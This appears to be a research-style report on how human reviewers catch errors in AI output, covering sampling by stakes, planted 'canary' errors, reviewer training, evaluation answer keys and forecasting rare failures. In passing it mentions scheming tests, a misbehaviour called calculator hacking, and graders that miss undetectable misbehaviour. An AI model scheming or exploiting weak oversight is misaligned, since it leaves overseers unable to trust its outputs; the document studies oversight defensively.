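### The choice under each view

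If training and earlier correction have removed the visible errors, choosing outputs that look suspicious is the worst of the four rules. AI flags help only if the flagging system detects different problems from the people and programs that came before it. Choosing outputs by their stakes still works, but reviewers then need to check them in depth to find any errors.

If people miss severe errors because those errors are rare, choosing outputs by stakes should also make reviewers more alert. In the clinic example, severe errors occur in 1 of 500 outputs overall but in 1 of 50 high-stakes ones, so reviewers who concentrate on high-stakes outputs see severe errors ten times as often. Planted errors could give them further practice.

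If serious errors are easier to notice, suspicion is a much better guide to which outputs to check, and quickly reading many outputs would stop most of the harm. Mohl and colleagues' results partly fit this view, since their scanners generally flagged flaws more often when people had graded them as more severe. But the grades combined how clear a flaw was with how much it mattered, so the clearer flaws may just have been easier to flag.

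If review is weak for every kind of error, which outputs people check matters less than how well they check them. Reviewers who catch 30% of errors miss the other 70% even in a perfectly chosen sample. Raising their catch rate to 60% would double the harm they prevent under any of the four rules.

Few organisations know which view fits their system, so relying on a single rule would be unwise. A sensible plan is to use most checks for high-stakes tasks, follow up on outputs the AI flags, and keep some thorough checks for a random sample of everything else. If reviewers keep finding serious errors in that sample, the organisation has misjudged the stakes or trusted the flags too much.

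### When an error can't be undone

The calculations so far add up the harm from missed errors, so a few are tolerable if the total is small. *Low stakes alignment*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes when this is reasonable. Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. In that case, what matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

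Christiano's formal version requires the system's total shortfall, compared with an ideal system, to grow no faster than *ρ* × *k* × √*T*, where *ρ* is the largest possible loss from one decision, *k* is the delay before retraining and *T* is the number of decisions. When the number of decisions quadruples, this limit only doubles, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision halves. Christiano expects neural networks to behave roughly like this if their training rewards the right things, but he can't prove it.

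Random checks suit low-stakes settings well because they show developers a representative sample of mistakes to correct. But reviewers still have to recognise the mistakes. Christiano warns that even a low-stakes world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

Checking a sample afterwards is too late when a single error could be irreversible. If an AI system takes 5,000 irreversible actions, an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of disastrous errors still allows five of them. People would have to check every such action before it takes effect. Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action an agent takes, because this adds friction without necessarily improving safety. That argument is reasonable for most actions, but much less so for the 0.8% that seem irreversible.

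Deciding whether to deploy a possibly dangerous AI system is an extreme case, because people can't sample from a single decision, though they could sample the research behind it. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an AI agent pick a few key papers for the safety assessment. This would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

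Another approach is to make more actions reversible, for example by keeping backups. However, Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 of the runs, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

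## How to train reviewers and keep them alert

Reviewers can check the right output and still let an error through. They may not look at the evidence that would expose it, or they may look without recognising what it means. They may also recognise the error but fail to correct it, like the member of staff in London who noticed the false diagnoses but saved the original summary.

The catch rate depends on all of these steps:

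**catch rate = chance of looking × chance of recognising, having looked × chance of correcting, having recognised**

The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues provides numbers for the formula. Of the 71 silent defects, people produced revealing evidence of 35, recognised 30 and fixed 26, a catch rate of 37%. This excludes two defects that people fixed in other ways. The table shows how the rate would change if one kind of failure disappeared and the others stayed as common as before.

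| Failure | Defects missed this way | Catch rate without this failure |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that would expose the defect | 34 | 74% |
| Evidence produced but not recognised | 5 | 43% |
| Defect recognised but not fixed | 4 | 42% |

Getting people to look would have helped far more than anything else. The 74% is optimistic, though, because people who didn't know what to test might also have struggled to understand the result. Other kinds of review have other weak points. In the heart-sound trial, for example, everyone heard the evidence, but some people abandoned correct answers.

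### Bursts of frequent targets

When errors are rare, people stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. Psychologists have found this very hard to change. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including pairing searchers, making people wait before answering and showing displays with several targets. According to Peltier and Becker, the only remedy that helped people find rare targets was inserting bursts, short runs of pictures in which targets were common and people received feedback.

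Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe a study in which people searched 1,000 X-ray pictures of luggage without learning whether their answers were right. Only 2% of the pictures contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 pictures, in which half the pictures had a target. People then missed no larger share of the rare targets than of the common ones. But they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from harmless objects stayed about the same. Caruso and colleagues explain that people who get feedback only during the bursts use them to judge how common targets are.

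Chen and Howe differ from Peltier and Becker on one point, reporting that frequent decoys also helped in the 2007 experiments, as long as they belonged to the same category as the rare target. A common tool made people better at finding a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44% of the pictures did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. If text works the same way, a reviewer who keeps finding typos will be no better at catching an invented diagnosis.

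Later tests on baggage screeners and on the specialists who examine cervical smears were more encouraging, since bursts also improved their ability to recognise targets, but the benefit wears off within a few dozen pictures. Bursts add a lot of work, as people in the 2007 experiment looked at 400 practice pictures to search 1,000 real ones.

### Single targets scattered through the work

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, tested a less disruptive method. In its first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in blocks of 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. In one block, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. Half the students saw these in a burst, and the other half saw them as *probes*. Each probe was a single display that always contained a T and appeared at a random point among the real ones. Both methods improved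 detection by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below about 2%.

In the next experiment, 160 students looked for a T or an O, both rare. When every probe contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. When the probes were split between the letters, students improved at both, but more at the one they saw more often.

Eye tracking of 32 further students helped explain this. Probes raised the students' detection rate from 68% to 76%, but the students didn't inspect more of the display before giving up. They looked earlier at shapes that resembled the letter in most of the probes. The share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at but failed to recognise didn't reliably change. Probes therefore seem to help mainly by getting people to look at targets they would otherwise overlook.

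In a final experiment with 81 students, probes raised detection from 69% to 74%, and feedback didn't reliably change the size of that gain. The researchers still recommend feedback, because a person who misses a probe won't otherwise know it was there.

Students hardly ever raised false alarms, with or without probes, because a T is unmistakable once someone has seen it. Many errors in a medical note or a research report are debatable even after someone has noticed them, so probes could still cause extra false alarms there.

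If these results carry over to AI output, the errors an organisation plants will influence which real errors its reviewers catch. Typos are easy to plant, but planting them would draw reviewers' attention to typos. Planting dangerous errors should help reviewers catch similar ones, which would do more to reduce harm. The planted errors don't have to match the real ones exactly, since the guns and knives in the 2007 bursts were different from those in the real search. But weapons have some features in common, while a wrong dose and a missing allergy have none, so practice with one may not help with the other.

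The same paper describes a different way to make people look. When researchers asked people to pick the item most like the target in every display, instead of saying whether a target was there, people no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones. The effect came back when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was really a target. Picking an item every time would not work at an airport, where every bag would produce a suspect, but it might suit written output better. A reviewer could name the claim most likely to be wrong in each document and look it up, so that evidence would settle the question instead of a second judgement.

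Peltier and Becker suggest choosing better searchers instead of trying to improve everyone. Five measures, including memory, sustained attention and performance when targets were common, explained more than half of the variation in how well 141 students found rare targets. An employer could give applicants a short test with many errors, which is much quicker than waiting to see how they handle rare ones.

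### Planted targets or a second reader

In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe tested whether the second reader's time would be better spent on practice. In their alternative, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images, called *catch trials*. These always contained a target and came with feedback, and they raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The researchers told participants about the extra images because a clinic couldn't hide them from its radiologists.

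Chen and Howe ran two experiments, each with 14 young volunteers as first readers and 20 others who checked their findings. In the experiment with letters hidden in visual noise, people with catch trials took an average of 23 seconds to decide that an image was empty, compared with 14 seconds under double reading. They probably both found more targets and raised more false alarms, but there was only weak evidence that they had become better at telling targets from non-targets. In the other experiment, with blurred discs that resembled tumours, detections and false alarms both rose, and the ability to tell targets from non-targets was about the same. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial.

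With so few first readers, a modest improvement could easily have gone undetected. A single first reader who matches double reading has also done well. Where misses are far worse than false alarms, the organisation may want reviewers to report errors more readily.

A second reader can help mainly by knowing things the first doesn't. The second reader may understand an error that the first doesn't, whereas catch trials only remind the first to keep looking. That advantage disappears when both readers have the same blind spots. Chen and Howe note that in the 2007 experiments, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

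### False threats at airports

Airports already plant false threats in screeners' daily work through *threat image projection*, which adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and gives the screener feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require the system. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who catch too few of the false threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

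The evidence that this helps is limited. The paper on probe trials cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. But performance data from the system are classified, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it helps screeners detect real weapons.

The false threats also don't always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene. In some images the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The screeners saw such problems in 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags.

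Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the false threats. If they caught some of them because the images looked artificial, they would catch a smaller share of real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, since about two thirds of the images looked realistic.

### Planted errors in the work of AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose something similar for people who supervise AI agents. They argue that supervising agents wears down the skills it requires, because people who approve one request after another stop reading closely and get less practice at the work itself. Among many other measures, they suggest planting known errors, or *canaries*, in an agent's output. People who miss canaries could be given a break, a different task or more training. The position paper argues for this idea but doesn't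 test it.

Suppose an AI agent prepares refunds for a shop and a person approves each batch. Occasionally, the review software changes one amount before the person sees the batch. If the person notices, the software tells them it was a test and restores the right amount. If the person approves the batch, the software has to block the payment and show the error. Either way, the person should then review the original batch, because someone who has just found a planted error may stop looking and miss a real one.

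Missing a single planted error reveals very little about a reviewer. Someone who normally catches 70% of planted errors will miss at least one of three about two thirds of the time. A rule that flags anyone who misses six or more out of ten would wrongly flag this reviewer about 5% of the time, and would overlook more than a third of reviewers whose catch rate had fallen to 40%. Supervisors therefore need either many planted errors or a response that does no harm when it is unnecessary, such as a short break.

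Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results for other purposes. Reviewers may also focus on the score instead of the work. A reviewer judged only on canaries could get full marks by rejecting everything, so the score has to include false alarms.

Reviewers may learn what planted errors look like, as some airport screeners seem to have done. An error inserted into an agent's report might differ in style from the surrounding text or contradict a log that was left unchanged. In the experiment by Schroter and colleagues, some *BMJ* reviewers found the published originals of the papers and realised that someone had deliberately corrupted their copies. They then looked harder for errors.

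Designers can also plant only the errors they can imagine. For example, an agent might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose, and few people would think to check whether reviewers notice that. Organisations could partly solve this by planting copies of real errors that complaints or audits later revealed. But errors that nobody has found would still be missing, and those may be the ones reviewers most need to practise on.

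Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviews take, since a reviewer who speeds up while approving just as much may have stopped reading. The programming experiment gives this some support. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But repairing a defect takes time, which explains part of the difference.

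It may also help if supervisors ask reviewers how thoroughly they checked. The programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful than their confidence, which was a poor guide. The 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed another rated their checking almost a point higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the task where they caught the defect. Eye movements and heart measurements gave no reliable warning.

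### How long alertness lasts

A visible failure can make people suspicious of an AI system, but perhaps only briefly. In the programming experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects right after a visible failure, but the six people who had a correct task in between fixed only 1 of 11. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for differences in task difficulty.

These numbers are very small. Even if the 11 attempts had been independent, the true rate in the second group could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 41%. The result is also odd, because people who met the silent defect before the visible failure fixed about 39%, and the six people should have done about that well if their suspicion had merely worn off. Perhaps one success made them more trusting than they were at the start, or perhaps they were less able or less lucky than the others. Dissanayake and colleagues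 call the finding suggestive.

Evidence suggests that bursts of frequent targets lose their effect quickly. If alertness fades within minutes, a yearly exercise with planted errors won't maintain it, and reviewers would need planted errors throughout the working day.

Learning about their own mistakes may affect reviewers for longer than seeing the AI fail. Among cases where participants had evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 before they saw the results of their first three solutions, and in 19 of 20 afterwards. Practice may have helped, but participants also learned from the results that their own checking had let errors through, which they could not have learned just from seeing that the AI can be wrong.

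### Teaching people to recognise errors

Even an alert reviewer can read an error without recognizing it. Schroter and colleagues tested whether brief training helps. They randomly assigned *BMJ* reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training, and sent everyone papers with planted errors before and after. The table gives the average number of major errors reviewers found, out of nine.

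| Paper | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| About six months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

Training raised the share of major errors found on the earlier paper from 24% to roughly a third. On the later paper, the advantage was half to two thirds as large and no longer statistically significant. The benefit was modest and may have faded, although most trainees had expected their reviews to improve.

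Training had a clearer effect on what reviewers recommended. All the papers deserved rejection. For the earlier paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejecting it, compared with 76% of the untrained reviewers. For the later paper, 91% of the self-taught group and 74% of the untrained group did. An editor might value a correct recommendation more than a longer list of errors, because it stops a bad paper even when the reviewer has missed most of its problems.

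Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, similarly found in a review of ten studies that training reviewers may slightly improve their detection of errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how complete the papers were.

A tool that takes reviewers through a checklist item by item may work better than a reminder. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), trained junior researchers using an online tool based on a checklist for clinical trials spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than journals' usual review process did. The study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the tool.

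Training can also help people find some kinds of errors but not others. *Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts* tested university students at the beginning and end of a one-semester writing course that trained them in peer review. They became better at finding surface errors and wrongly marked far fewer correct passages, but they got no better at finding problems with the text as a whole. If training for AI review had the same result, reviewers would catch more errors overall but still miss the more serious ones. A course should therefore test people separately on the errors that could do the most harm.

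Nobody can list every possible error, so another approach is to teach reviewers what correct work looks like. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* (2021), beginners learned to recognise 14 kinds of harmless object instead of weapons, and could then search simulated baggage effectively. Someone who reviews AI-written discharge summaries could similarly study many good ones until anything out of place stands out. This might catch errors that no trainer had thought of, but not a summary that names the wrong knee, because it would look as normal as a correct one.

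### Getting recognised errors corrected

In London, the reviewer had already found the error, so more alertness or knowledge wouldn't have helped. Software could have helped by showing the corrected and original versions side by side and prompting the reviewer to choose which to save. The four programmers' defects that people recognised but didn't repair call for a different remedy, such as an easy way to pass the problem to a colleague.

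Reviewers may also have reasons not to report the errors they notice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody should review output they would benefit from approving, and that employers should drop targets that reward volume. A reviewer who has to clear 80 documents a day loses time on every error they report, and serious errors often take the longest.

### When the reviewer lacks evidence or expertise

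Reviewers can't detect some errors from the text alone. Someone who has only the written note can't tell that an AI system dropped the word "null" from a test result. Planted errors and warnings can make this reviewer more suspicious, but without more evidence they will flag more notes without getting better at choosing which to flag. Suppose 100 of 10,000 notes contain such an error. A reviewer who flags 30% of the notes at random will catch about 30 of the errors and raise about 2,970 false alarms. To catch more errors without adding false alarms, the reviewer needs the test result, the recording of the consultation or the agent's log.

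Expertise is harder to provide. The 12 people with teaching experience who accepted a wrong account of cell division needed to know more biology, which a course on typical AI mistakes wouldn't have taught them. In the programming experiment, one participant accepted code once it passed the tests, but admitted to understanding only what it should produce and not all of how it worked. The less experienced programmers caught fewer silent defects than the others but were no less confident.

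Schroter and colleagues mention earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews, though people who choose such training may differ in other ways. An organisation that can't wait years for its reviewers to learn a subject has to send the output to someone who already knows it. It also has to let reviewers say they can't judge something, without treating this as a failure. Mitchell and colleagues say experts should regularly do the work without AI, so they keep the knowledge they need to check the AI's output.

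For the hardest safety research, there may be no such expert. Planted errors can't solve this problem, because whoever plants them has to know the right answer first.

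## How to design evaluations that count hidden and harmful errors

An evaluation needs an *answer key*, a record of which outputs are right. Often the key is just what human judges approved, so an error the judges can't see counts as a success.

Suppose 20 of an AI system's 100 answers are wrong but judges notice only 12, so the evaluation reports a 12% error rate. After retraining, 25 answers are wrong but judges notice only five, so the reported rate falls to 5% while the real one rises to 25%. Wen's experiment had a similar result, with approval rising while accuracy barely changed.

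Careful studies can have a similar problem. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, ran an AI model over 800 real reports from a Chinese hospital. The model flagged 207 reports, and senior radiologists confirmed 117 errors. The paper gives the error rate as 14.6%, but this counts only errors that the model flagged. The model had caught 84% of planted errors in an earlier test. If it caught the same share here, there were about 139 errors, and if it caught only half, there were 234.

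### Where the right answers come from

Researchers who plant errors know where they are, but errors are hard to plant correctly. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Without those checks, a judge that correctly found nothing missing would have been marked wrong.

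Planted errors are also more clear-cut than natural ones. Fox and colleagues took the two automated checkers that worked best on planted omissions and ran them with the same settings on 261 real AI-written notes. One checker's false alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 22.4%, and the other's rose from 6.2% to 44.2%. Some of these alarms were probably correct, because real notes leave out many things that an audit may not have recorded.

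To check a summary, evaluators can list the facts in the source and look for each one in the summary. This can work better than comparing the summary with an expert's version. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from public datasets against the transcripts, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. The average was about 11 per note in one dataset and 7 in the other. If these notes had been the standard, an AI note that repeated a clinician's omission would have scored as correct. By contrast, when AI models listed the facts in transcripts of scripted consultations, they included 646 of the 650 facts the scriptwriters had listed.

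A fact list doesn't determine which facts a note needs, though. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial products. Fox and colleagues, who ran the audit alongside their own study, say the share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how strict the review standard was. A fact list also can't reveal a question the doctor should have asked but didn't.

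Computer checks depend least on what a reader notices. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) examines the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an AI system largely wrote in the proof-checking language Lean. The proof fills about 175,000 files, and no person has read them all. Lean checks whether the theorems follow from the axioms. People still had to confirm that the theorems state the Riemann hypothesis, a far smaller job than reading the proof.

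A computer check can correct a human one. A volunteer who was helping to shorten the proof searched the text, concluded that eight pieces were unused and deleted them. The software then failed to build because the search had missed a use written in a slightly different form, and a second change restored six of the pieces three minutes later. But such checks cover only what somebody has specified, so they miss silent defects.

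Later outcomes can reveal errors that no reviewer or test designer imagined, as when a customer finds that a product lacks a promised feature. But this evidence arrives late, sometimes too late, and shows only the harm that occurred, not the harm an error could have caused.

Each answer key has gaps, so an evaluator should use at least two. A hospital could plant errors to measure how often its reviewers catch them, and have a separate team compare a sample of real notes with the recordings without a time limit.

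### What to report

An evaluation should report both the plain catch rate and the harm-weighted one. The table gives both rates for the two checkers that Fox and colleagues tested on planted omissions. The third and fourth rows are calculated from their counts, and the fourth is also based on the assumption that a critical omission is ten times as harmful as any other.

| Measure | Fact-by-fact checker | Single-prompt checker |
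|---|---|---|
| All omissions caught | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions caught | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Less serious omissions caught | 8.5% | 13.4% |
| Harm-weighted catch rate | 37% | 55% |
| False alarms on complete notes | 2.7% | 6.2% |

Both checkers stop a larger share of the harm than of the omissions. The fact-by-fact checker is designed to flag a note only if a fact graded critical is missing. The critical omissions were also somewhat easier to find, since 56% of them left no trace elsewhere in the note, compared with 46% of the others.

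The weight of ten is a guess, and others may prefer another. An evaluation should therefore publish the catch rate and the number of errors at each level of severity, so that readers can apply their own weights. Raising the weight above ten hardly changes the results here, because critical omissions already account for most of the harm at ten. A weight of 100 gives 39% and 59%.

Evaluations should report the false alarm rate alongside every catch rate. Another system that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 99.0% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 98.7% of the complete ones. Two simpler judges caught 40% to 42% of the omissions, more than either checker in the table, and flagged 32% of the complete notes.

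Some studies report *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, but precision depends heavily on how common errors are. The model that Shen and colleagues tested had a precision of 91.5% when half the reports contained planted errors and 56.5% on the real reports. Its false alarms also rose, from 5 to about 11 per 100 reports.

Someone also has to check the flags on supposedly correct documents, because some of those flags will identify real errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* describes a procedure that classifies each clear criticism of an unaltered paper as a real problem, a false alarm or an ambiguous case.

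### Grading severity

Catch rates by severity are only as good as the grades. Researchers often measure agreement between graders with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

*To Err Is Human* (2025) examined mistakes in published AI papers. Human reviewers confirmed 263 mistakes and classified 86 of them as substantive. An AI checker classified 76 as substantive, including 62 of those 86. The classifications matched for 225 of the 263 mistakes, or 86%. Chance alone would have produced 57% agreement, so kappa is about 0.66.

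Fox and colleagues found that pairs of AI models agreed much less about the importance of facts when they graded without written criteria (kappa 0.177) than with a written rubric (0.662). However, the run without a rubric compared two generations of one company's model on 171 facts, while the run with a rubric compared models from different companies on 683. The rubric probably helped, but these figures don't show how much. It also made both models grade more severely.

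Two models can agree and both be wrong, so people need to check the rubric as well. Two clinicians used it to grade 32 separate findings. Their grades matched the original in 25 cases and differed by one grade in the other seven.

If severity grades are unreliable, an evaluator could easily conclude that harm and detectability are unrelated when they aren't. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of severe errors and 40% of minor ones, but a fifth of the errors in each graded group belong in the other. The measured catch rates will be 64% and 46%, which shrinks the gap from 30 points to 18.

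Graders must not know which errors reviewers caught. Someone who knows that five doctors overlooked an error may decide that it wasn't very serious, or may find it more alarming for that reason. Either reaction would create a link between harm and detectability that came from the grading. Grades moved considerably in Fox and colleagues' study, where a physician reviewed ten missing facts that the fact-by-fact checker had rated critical. Without knowing the checker's ratings, the physician agreed that one was critical. After a second look that wasn't blind, the physician agreed about six. Fox and colleagues attribute half the gap to context that the physician hadn't weighed in the first, quick look, which suggests that blind graders need the full case and enough time.

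### Estimating missed errors from overlap

Evaluators without an answer key sometimes estimate the number of missed errors from how much two reviewers' findings overlap. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting wild animals, and software engineers have used it since 1992. It requires a record of how many errors only the first inspector found, only the second found, and both found, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains. The simplest version is:

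**estimated total = first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds ÷ shared finds**

Suppose two reviewers each find 40 errors, including 32 that both find. The second reviewer found 32 of the first reviewer's 40, or 80%. If the second reviewer also found 80% of all errors, then the 40 errors they found are 80% of a total of 50. Together, the reviewers found 48 different errors, so about two are left.

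If the document also contains 50 errors that neither reviewer can see, the two lists don't change, so the estimate is still 50 even though the true total is 100 and 52 errors are left. The method assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to catch, which is false for hidden errors. If each reviewer had a 10% chance of catching each hidden error, the estimate would rise only to about 62.

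False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If each reviewer in the first example also reported ten correct passages as errors, and none of those passages appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 50 × 50 ÷ 32, or about 78. An evaluator could therefore get a believable total from two large mistakes that partly cancel out.

The method works better when the two sources of evidence fail for different reasons. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used it to count AI agents' actions missing from the logs. With two logs that tended to lose records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of what the agents had changed by the end raised the count to 269 of 277. (Theodoro excluded 23 other runs because of data problems.) For reviewers, the equivalent would be one person who reads a report and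 another who repeats the calculation without reading it.

The estimate doesn't show when its assumptions have failed. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the final record couldn't show. The interval was barely wider than before but contained the true number only 19% of the time.

Planting errors can reveal blind spots that systems share, which measuring the overlap between their findings can't do. Every system Litvak tested missed the same seven errors, and he knew about them only because he had planted them. He suggests estimating the true number of errors of each type by dividing the number found by the catch rate for that type, but notes that this doesn't work for types that no system catches.

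### Forecasting rare failures

A severe error may be too rare to appear in any test of practical size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such errors from a small test. A model can give different answers to the same query, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if its answer in the test was harmless. Jones and colleagues estimated this probability for each query in the test, took the ten highest values and extended their trend to larger numbers of queries.

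The trend is a straight line on a suitable scale, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁴ chance of producing a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10³ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. It should then shrink to 2.25 for 10,000 queries and about 1.7 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have roughly a 1 in 50 chance.

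When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. They tried the method only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the evaluation, with the same kinds of query in both. Real users may ask for things that the evaluation didn't include.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made harmful answers easier to observe by altering a model to give them more often, then corrected for the change. An answer that is 100 times more likely from the altered model than from the original counts as a hundredth of an answer. This let them estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also showed that testing a request only once can be misleading. One small model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous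 requests when asked once, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures in stages. If a tenth of prompts produce fairly bad behaviour, a tenth of those produce worse behaviour, and a tenth of those produce the worst, the probability of the worst is 1 in 1,000. Each stage needs only a modest sample. The probabilities apply to artificial prompts, though, so they don't measure how often real users would see the behaviour. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) goes beyond estimation and trains a model so that forecasts of its highest risks are more accurate.

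All of these methods need a way to detect failures. Angell and colleagues used an AI judge, Jones and colleagues looked for particular words or answers, and Eshra and colleagues measured excessive length and repetition. If a judge detects only 30% of harmful outputs, the estimated probability will be about 30% of the true one, and if it detects none, the estimate will be zero whatever statistical method is used.

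Checking forecasts against real use doesn't necessarily reveal errors that the graders miss. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and used AI graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release they counted again in real conversations. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later count. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behaviour called calculator hacking, and the later count was 35.2, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real conditions well enough. But the same graders produced both counts, so misbehaviour they can't detect would be missing from both, and the two numbers would still match.

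### An experiment that would test the link

Experiments so far have seldom separated how harmful an error is from how it looks or how common it is. A better experiment would vary all three independently. Clinical notes are a good subject because researchers can check the notes against a recording of the consultation. The consultations should be scripted or archived, so that nobody's care depends on the notes.

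Researchers would first correct a large set of AI-written notes against the recordings, then plant errors in some of them. As in the simpler experiment with paired errors, separate panels would rate how harmful each error could be and how odd it looks. The researchers would choose errors so that half the severe ones and half the minor ones look normal. They could place them as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* did, by spreading 12 errors for each paper over three copies, so that every type appeared once at every level without filling any copy with errors. The levels in that paper weren't comparable between types, so this experiment would need a single scale of harm.

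To separate the effects of harm and rarity, the researchers would randomly assign reviewers to two groups. In one group, 2% of notes would contain a severe error and 20% a minor one. In the other, these shares would be reversed. Both groups would see the same total number of errors, and neither would get feedback, since feedback after every answer seems to exaggerate the effect of rarity.

Each group would have to review 20,000 notes to see 400 errors of the rarer kind, which would take 1,000 hours at three minutes a note. Four hundred errors are roughly enough to detect a ten-point gap in catch rates, but somewhat too few if reviewers differ greatly in skill. Comparing only the errors that look normal would take twice as many notes.

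Planted errors can't show which errors survive training and correction, so the experiment also needs natural ones. A separate team would use the recordings to list and grade every error it could find in uncorrected AI drafts. A first reviewer would then correct some of the drafts, and new reviewers would check either the original or the corrected version. The researchers could make the same comparison between drafts from a model before and after it is trained for human approval.

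| View | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Training and correction leave hidden errors | Reviewers miss more of the errors that remain after correction or training than of the original ones. For a link with harm, the increase must be larger for severe errors. |
| Rare errors are missed because they are rare | Reviewers miss more severe errors where those are rare, and more minor errors where those are rare. |
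| Serious errors are easier to notice | Reviewers catch more of the severe errors in both groups. If this holds among equally odd errors, the stakes themselves matter. If it holds only among natural errors, severe errors probably just look odder. |
| Review is weak for errors of every kind | Catch rates are low and nearly equal across harm, appearance and rarity. |

More than one of these could happen. For example, reviewers might catch severe errors more often than minor ones in both groups, but by a smaller margin where severe errors are rare. That would support both the view that rarity makes severe errors harder to catch and the view that severity makes errors easier to notice. The size of each effect would show which matters more in ordinary work.

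The researchers should also record which correct statements reviewers wrongly flag, and how harmful each would have been had it been false. That would show whether reviewers are better at judging high-stakes statements or only more suspicious of them.

A small experiment will often find no difference in catch rates between kinds of error even when one exists, so evidence that reviewers are equally bad at catching every kind needs particular care. Researchers should decide beforehand how small a gap is negligible. To measure a gap to within five percentage points when catch rates are near 50%, they would need about 770 independent judgements of each kind of error.

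AI safety research has no recording to check an AI's work against. Researchers could instead train a model to have a dangerous flaw and ask AI agents to assess it. When the agents miss the flaw, the researchers could see whether human reviewers notice the omission. They could then repeat the test with a harmless flaw that is equally hard to find and compare how often reviewers catch each omission. The results would cover only flaws that people know how to create.
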